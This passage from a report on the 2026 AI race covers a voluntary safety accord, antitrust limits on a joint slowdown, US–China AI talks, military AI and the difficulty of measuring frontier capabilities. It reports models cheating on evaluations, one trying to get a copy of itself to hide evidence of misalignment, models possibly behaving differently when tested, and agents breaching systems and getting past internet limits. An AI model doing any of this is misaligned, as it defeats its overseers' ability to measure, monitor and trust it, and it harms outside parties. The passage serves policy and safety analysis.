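- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it allows for the possibility that governments will later turn the steps into law.

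The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit even if one faced much easier tests. A developer that fears falling behind would have a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Much of the accord was not new to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 framework already provided for an internal safety group, a board committee to oversee it, and outside testing in some cases. Anthropic's policy already included external reviews of its risk reports. The accord may change more at developers whose own rules were weaker. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg welcomed it as a reason for people to be more confident that the technology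 would work as intended. Under the accord, each company promises to check its own work but makes no promise to wait for the others, so he could support it without accepting a slowdown.

### Competition law as an obstacle

An agreement between AI developers to slow down might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This normally protects customers, since rivals that agree to produce less can charge more. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, would only partly protect such an agreement.

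Amodei anticipated the problem and asked for a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits. Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing" confidence in the safety of its models. He did not claim that developers could already agree on a speed.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They will need to show that these statements amount to an agreement, not just several executives saying they like an idea.

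The plaintiffs say it is illegal for developers to coordinate a slowdown, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If the courts accept this distinction, companies will be free to slow down individually but not to agree on a common limit. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common limit would.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Officials have shown little interest. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that companies don't need an exemption because the law already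 permits genuine work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both men.

Kanter is probably right about most forms of safety work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement to share safety information. Neither needed a new law. In 2014, the competition authorities stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, which is a useful model for AI according to Mondaq's analysis. But the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

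Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even when a court would allow it. Anthropic asked the government for guidance as early as 2024, so its concern predates Amodei's essay. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out, and Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has offered to meet with any lab that has a concern. Congress could also pass a law limiting how fast companies develop AI, and they then wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

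In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Competition law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it can't explain all of the developers' failures to act. It didn't stop any of them from keeping a promise to pause alone or from publishing how long they test each model.

### What developers would do without rivals

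Measuring the effect of competition would require comparing today's developers with similar developers that had no rivals, and none exist. Even a company with no competitors might train its models quickly and test them badly to satisfy customers and investors.

A rival's pause could provide a partial test if researchers could see whether other developers then relaxed or sped up. The pauses of 2026 are poor tests because they were too short to change anyone's position much and followed an attack that alarmed the whole industry. If another developer became more careful in August, it might have been responding to the attack rather than to OpenAI's restraint.

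Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI waited until 23 October to disclose that it had resumed training on 1 October. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

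Self-reporting probably makes developers look more restrained than they are, because companies have strong reasons to announce a pause and to hide that they cut a test short to beat a rival. Evaluators who work inside several companies could record both pauses and shortened tests, if their contracts let them publish their findings.

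## What the United States and China have done

A developer that wants to slow down must also take its government into account. American and Chinese leaders both treat AI as vital to national power, but a state can compete over sales, chips, military speed or influence without racing to build AGI.

### American policy

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official call for such a race. Rendall and colleagues report that it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission cannot start such a programme itself, and private companies still build the leading American models.

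The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan proposes lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also proposes research into how to control AI and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. Most of the plan would suit a government that simply wanted a larger AI industry, whatever it believed about AGI.

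President Trump's statements are just as ambiguous. In September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. In November he repeated the slogan as "whoever wins SI wins", according to the Epoch Times story *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the administration's name for AI in general. An official who promises to win the "SI race" may only mean that American companies will sell more AI products, so the phrase is poor evidence that the government is pursuing ASI.

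Export controls are better evidence, because they cost American companies sales. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to train frontier models. But it has also loosened the rules repeatedly, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. The best chip China can now buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model that needs a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, three days before Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

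If the US government were convinced that AGI was near and would decide the balance of power, it would probably not sell China any H200 chips, unless it thought the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

### Chinese policy

China's main AI policy focuses on using the technology widely. The AI Plus plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It targets more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could reach both targets with models well short of AGI. In July 2026, China also founded an international organisation for cooperation on AI, which suggests it wants influence over the rules as well as the technology.

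Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards ASI. Chinese companies can pursue AGI without orders from the state, as American companies do, so these statements are weak evidence of the government's aims.

Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, noting that secrecy and technology controls have not reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They judge only China's public statements and behaviour, which is sensible because outsiders might not notice a secret programme.

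China's chip purchases are also hard to interpret. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chip industry. A country in a hurry to train the largest models would probably buy every good chip it could, but one preparing for a long contest might accept a slower start to escape American control. It might also get computing power in other ways, such as renting it abroad or smuggling chips.

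The public evidence therefore fits a contest over chips, markets and military power better than a race between governments to AGI. The companies are the ones openly pursuing AGI. Even if governments are not racing to AGI, the risk of reaching it inadvertently may not be much lower, because a government that removes rules to help its AI industry also removes them for the companies trying to build general AI.

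### Would a lead be worth the danger?

People who want their country to race fear that a rival's lead could be decisive. Some analysts worry that a state with superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every missile.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead could also make AI safer. A country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of it to do more alignment work at the most dangerous time, and could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first part of this argument, since a team that is further ahead can be more cautious. But a real government would have to know how large its lead was and be willing to give some of it up.

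Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would be willing. They say it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and they point to its dismissal of federal AI staff in early 2025, including people who worked on safety. The Action Plan's proposals for safety research are some evidence of concern, though they are only proposals. Rendall and colleagues also question whether China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence and then accept American terms. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and they reply that an American monopoly on it could empower a dictator in the United States.

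James Fearon, in an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes that a lead in AI would be decisive. A nuclear power can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off outside networks. An attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and it could lose several cities if the plan failed even once. Fearon concludes that even a state with far better AI and a much larger economy couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the winner of an AI race would gain much less than supporters of racing hope, and the race would still have exposed everyone to its risks.

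However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that a government might attack a rival's AGI programme because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues see some reasons to doubt this would happen soon. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly go to war with a nuclear power. But Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to grow if one side's AI were clearly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

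Much also depends on the size of the lead. In VOA's coverage of the talks between the two countries, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument, because the American lead may be too small to let the United States slow down for caution's sake, yet still large enough to alarm China.

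### How talk of a race can start one

Suppose that American officials believe China is racing to AGI when it is concentrating on adoption. In response, they remove safety rules at home and restrict chip exports. Chinese officials can't tell whether these steps are defensive, so they invest in their own chips and frontier models. The Americans now have the evidence of a race that they lacked at the start, though neither government lied or wanted this result. In the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, such a change in expectations is enough to move both sides from restraint to racing.

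Edemilson Paraná describes a similar cycle in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Bessent's account of weak H200 sales fits the first half, and November's new controls could be an example of the second. But NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who attributes the controls to divisions within the Trump administration. China also has an obvious interest in blaming American restrictions. The argument is more persuasive because Rendall and colleagues, who don't share that interest, also think that talk of a race could push China into one.

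AI companies benefit from the idea of a race because it gives them an argument for more data centres, more energy and fewer regulations. Paraná notes that OpenAI has called AI a race that the United States "can and must win". In August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to gain from competitive policies. The Cold War "missile gap" is a well-known example of a threat that turned out to be much smaller than claimed.

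Given these motives, governments should look for evidence from people who don't sell AI. The motives don't settle whether China is racing, because a company can profit from a true warning. Companies also want different policies. Nvidia, for example, loses sales when Washington responds to the supposed race by keeping its chips out of China.

### The pressure to use AI in war

Armed forces can feel rushed even if neither country is trying to build AGI. If officers in two armies each spend ten minutes checking a machine's recommendation before acting on it, an army that drops the check can strike ten minutes sooner. The other may then drop its own check for fear of being too late, even if its commanders don't trust the machine. Once both have done so, neither has a speed advantage and both make more mistakes.

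The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It also sets a goal of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. If a developer's own tests missed a dangerous ability, military testers would have little time to find it before the model gained access to sensitive systems. Frudd reports that in September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

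China has similar ambitions. Its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Planners on each side can therefore cite the other's plans as a reason to hurry.

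Liao fears that wartime commanders could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But the pressure to move quickly is better documented than the disaster it might cause, and Liao says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

Nuclear weapons are the most worrying case. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might tempt a weaker state that was losing ground. An enemy could also trick an AI system into misreading a crisis. But Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort decisions.

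Some American politicians want firmer limits. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. By late November, Congress had passed neither.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

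At their summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two official accounts similar. Both describe a dialogue about risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November. But the White House says the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry still calls it AI.

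The two sides differ more about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants other countries to have more of a say. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it also calls for a shared definition of major risks and for rules on which incidents each side must report, how soon, and the consequences of failing to report them.

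Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. The channel could cover a stolen model, a cyberattack or a laboratory accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. They would then have to agree on when to alert each other.

A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's systems, the American government would need a quick and credible way to tell China that it had not ordered an attack.

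The channel would be much less useful for an inadvertent crossing. A developer can't report a crossing it hasn't noticed, and a government that did know of one might keep it secret to protect its lead. The channel also doesn't limit the speed of development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain restraint because they see each other's progress. An incident report, however, would reveal a failure but not necessarily how capable the AI system was.

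Bessent's plans for November went further. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This could help developers in both countries recognise when a model has reached general capability, if the methods were good and the companies used them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

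Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't defined them, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

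This last agreement is known from Bessent's account and appears in no written statement from the talks. Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech site Volny, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It also notes a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored. An army that feared being slower than its opponent could keep a person in the process but give them only seconds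 to decide.

The next session of the AI dialogue was scheduled separately for 27 November, a date both governments had confirmed, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site udn. It is unclear whether the session took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen loosely met the November deadline, but it did not remove the need for officials to work out what counts as an incident and who would answer the call.

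Few experts expect the talks to restrain the race soon. McGuire suspects that September's modest results are close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump has agreed to talk partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a Chinese model that closed the gap could put the dialogue at risk when it was most needed.

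## Whether developers would notice a crossing

An incident channel between governments only helps if somebody notices something to report. If a model reached general capability, the developer would probably be the one to notice, because it has the model, its test results and the records of its agents' work. In 2026, however, developers and outside evaluators repeatedly struggled to establish what a model could do, even when they had access to it.

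### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. It then fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can work. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, and it may finish them much faster.

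When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
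|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the test is reliable |

The estimates range from a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks, counting eight-hour days. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, models would take about a year and a half to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

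None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although getting around a test is also a skill, and one that matters for containing a model. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

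METR considered none of the estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, but a judgement that relies on the trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when a developer most needs an accurate one.

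The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A developer can therefore know fairly well how fast its models are improving without knowing whether the latest one has passed a particular capability threshold.

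Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

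METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### One model, two puzzle scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a similar puzzle on a different kind of test, ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, which is a benchmark of simple, unfamiliar games. A player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

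ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit in the model's memory.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
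|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize considers both results valid. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to anyone worried about a dangerous ability, because customers and thieves would both use the model with its memory switched on.

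OpenAI was "puzzled" when Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, since it had beaten much more complicated games and solved an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to a harness that threw away Sol's reasoning after each move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

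This is good evidence that a developer can underestimate its own model, which is how an unrecognised crossing would begin. It is also evidence that developers can find such mistakes. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a disappointing score on a famous benchmark. A developer has much less reason to question a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, because that score allows it to release the model.

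### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might later decide AGI had been created at about this time, and "it might be about this model". Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither a definition nor enough evidence. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he and Miles Brundage had drawn up, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but did not claim it was AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

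Part of the dispute arose because many reports carelessly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large rise.

Better reporting would not have settled the matter, though, because the evidence is mixed on whether GPT-6 Astra meets the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. OpenAI didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI.

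Brockman may have been wrong about Astra, but he expected people to date the arrival of AGI by looking back, after they had already been using it. If he was right about that, people could fail to recognise a crossing even with no hidden ability or faulty test, because they would all have the same results but no agreed way to interpret them.

### When a model recognises the test

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use, and Rendall and colleagues note that the models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A model might hold back, so that its developer underestimates its ability, or behave unusually well, so that its developer overestimates its safety.

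METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

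After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. When it launched its next model, Astra, the company reported that without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising such tests. The score can't distinguish between these, and METR doubts that any traditional test before release could. To tell which is true, evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

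So far, this is more a reason to distrust reassuring results than evidence of a hidden crossing. The disputes over Sol's time horizon and Astra's puzzle score came from scoring rules and software settings, and could have arisen without either model concealing an ability.

### Abrupt abilities, and whether they are an illusion

Even if tests miss an ability, a developer who predicted when it would appear might still be ready for it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how far such predictions are possible. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

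Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, much of the improvement became gradual.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰:

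| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If the success rate on single steps rose steadily from 80% to 99%, a researcher who measured only whole tasks would see an ability appear with almost no warning.

Abilities that appear abruptly under an all-or-nothing measure can still be dangerous. Such a measure is often the one that matters for safety, because someone breaking into a computer network needs a whole sequence of steps to work. But if the individual steps improve smoothly, a developer that tracks them has a chance of foreseeing the ability, even without having sought it.

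Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it still is to forecast AI capabilities. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% earlier in 2026. Sol then reached 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Once a frontier model understood a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

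### How Mythos and Astra became skilled at hacking

Anthropic has said that it did not specifically train its model Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is probably the clearest case of a leading company's model gaining an ability the company did not seek. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and the result had a plain explanation. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program has most of the knowledge needed to exploit it, so a developer that trains a model to find and repair flaws should expect it to gain some ability to exploit them.

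Astra is a better test of whether a developer can recognise a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level. In testing, Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, where Sol had scored 78.5%. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. The programmer Simon Willison collected these figures.

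OpenAI therefore recognised this crossing before releasing the model, which counts against the idea that developers are bound to miss one. Hacking ability is easier to recognise, however, because developers can test directly whether a program breaks into a system. No comparable test exists for general capability.

It is less clear whether OpenAI was prepared. In August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, which implies that some work had been going on under weaker ones. So for some time before August, the company was working with a model that might already have needed the safeguards its framework requires during development. This is evidence that OpenAI was partly unprepared when the model crossed a threshold, though the threshold was for one dangerous skill, not AGI.

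### How long it took people to find out

The incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because someone had to notice what AI agents were doing outside a test's intended limits. One was an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal. The table gives the dates of three others, taken from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from press reports by Fortune, Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

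| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; full report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent got around internet limits during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

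In the first case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In the second, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement, though Anthropic may have known for part of that time. The third was much quicker, perhaps because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after July.

These delays concern what agents did, not what they were capable of. A company can know exactly how skilled a model is and still fail to watch it. But a developer might take longer to notice a new ability to do research or to plan over several weeks than to notice an attack on another company, because only the attack leaves traces and a victim who complains. The table also probably makes detection look better than it is, since it can only include incidents that somebody detected.

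### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

More direct evidence comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, including an early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

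If METR is right, this was an unrecognised crossing, and the review appeared 16 weeks after the date it concerns. Anthropic had drawn the line well short of general capability, and no disaster followed. But an early warning that comes four months late leaves less time to act before the danger arrives.

There had been signs that Anthropic's method could miss something. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

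METR then spent 11 weeks studying this speed-up. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributes most of the increase to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as one of the marks of a "highly capable" model. The interval includes values above and below a doubling, so even an evaluator with unusual access can't be sure whether the company has reached it.

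In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. By thezvi's account, METR's own team had predicted no substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A developer that relied on such forecasts would have been unprepared.

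### What only the developer can see

Outsiders would learn of a crossing even later than developers. The Indian Express describes three models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released by early November. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic also said that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain.

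The continuing acceleration shows up only when unreleased internal models are included, though. Using only public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's public tracker of time horizons covers released models, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a measurement may come some time after release or not at all.

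METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

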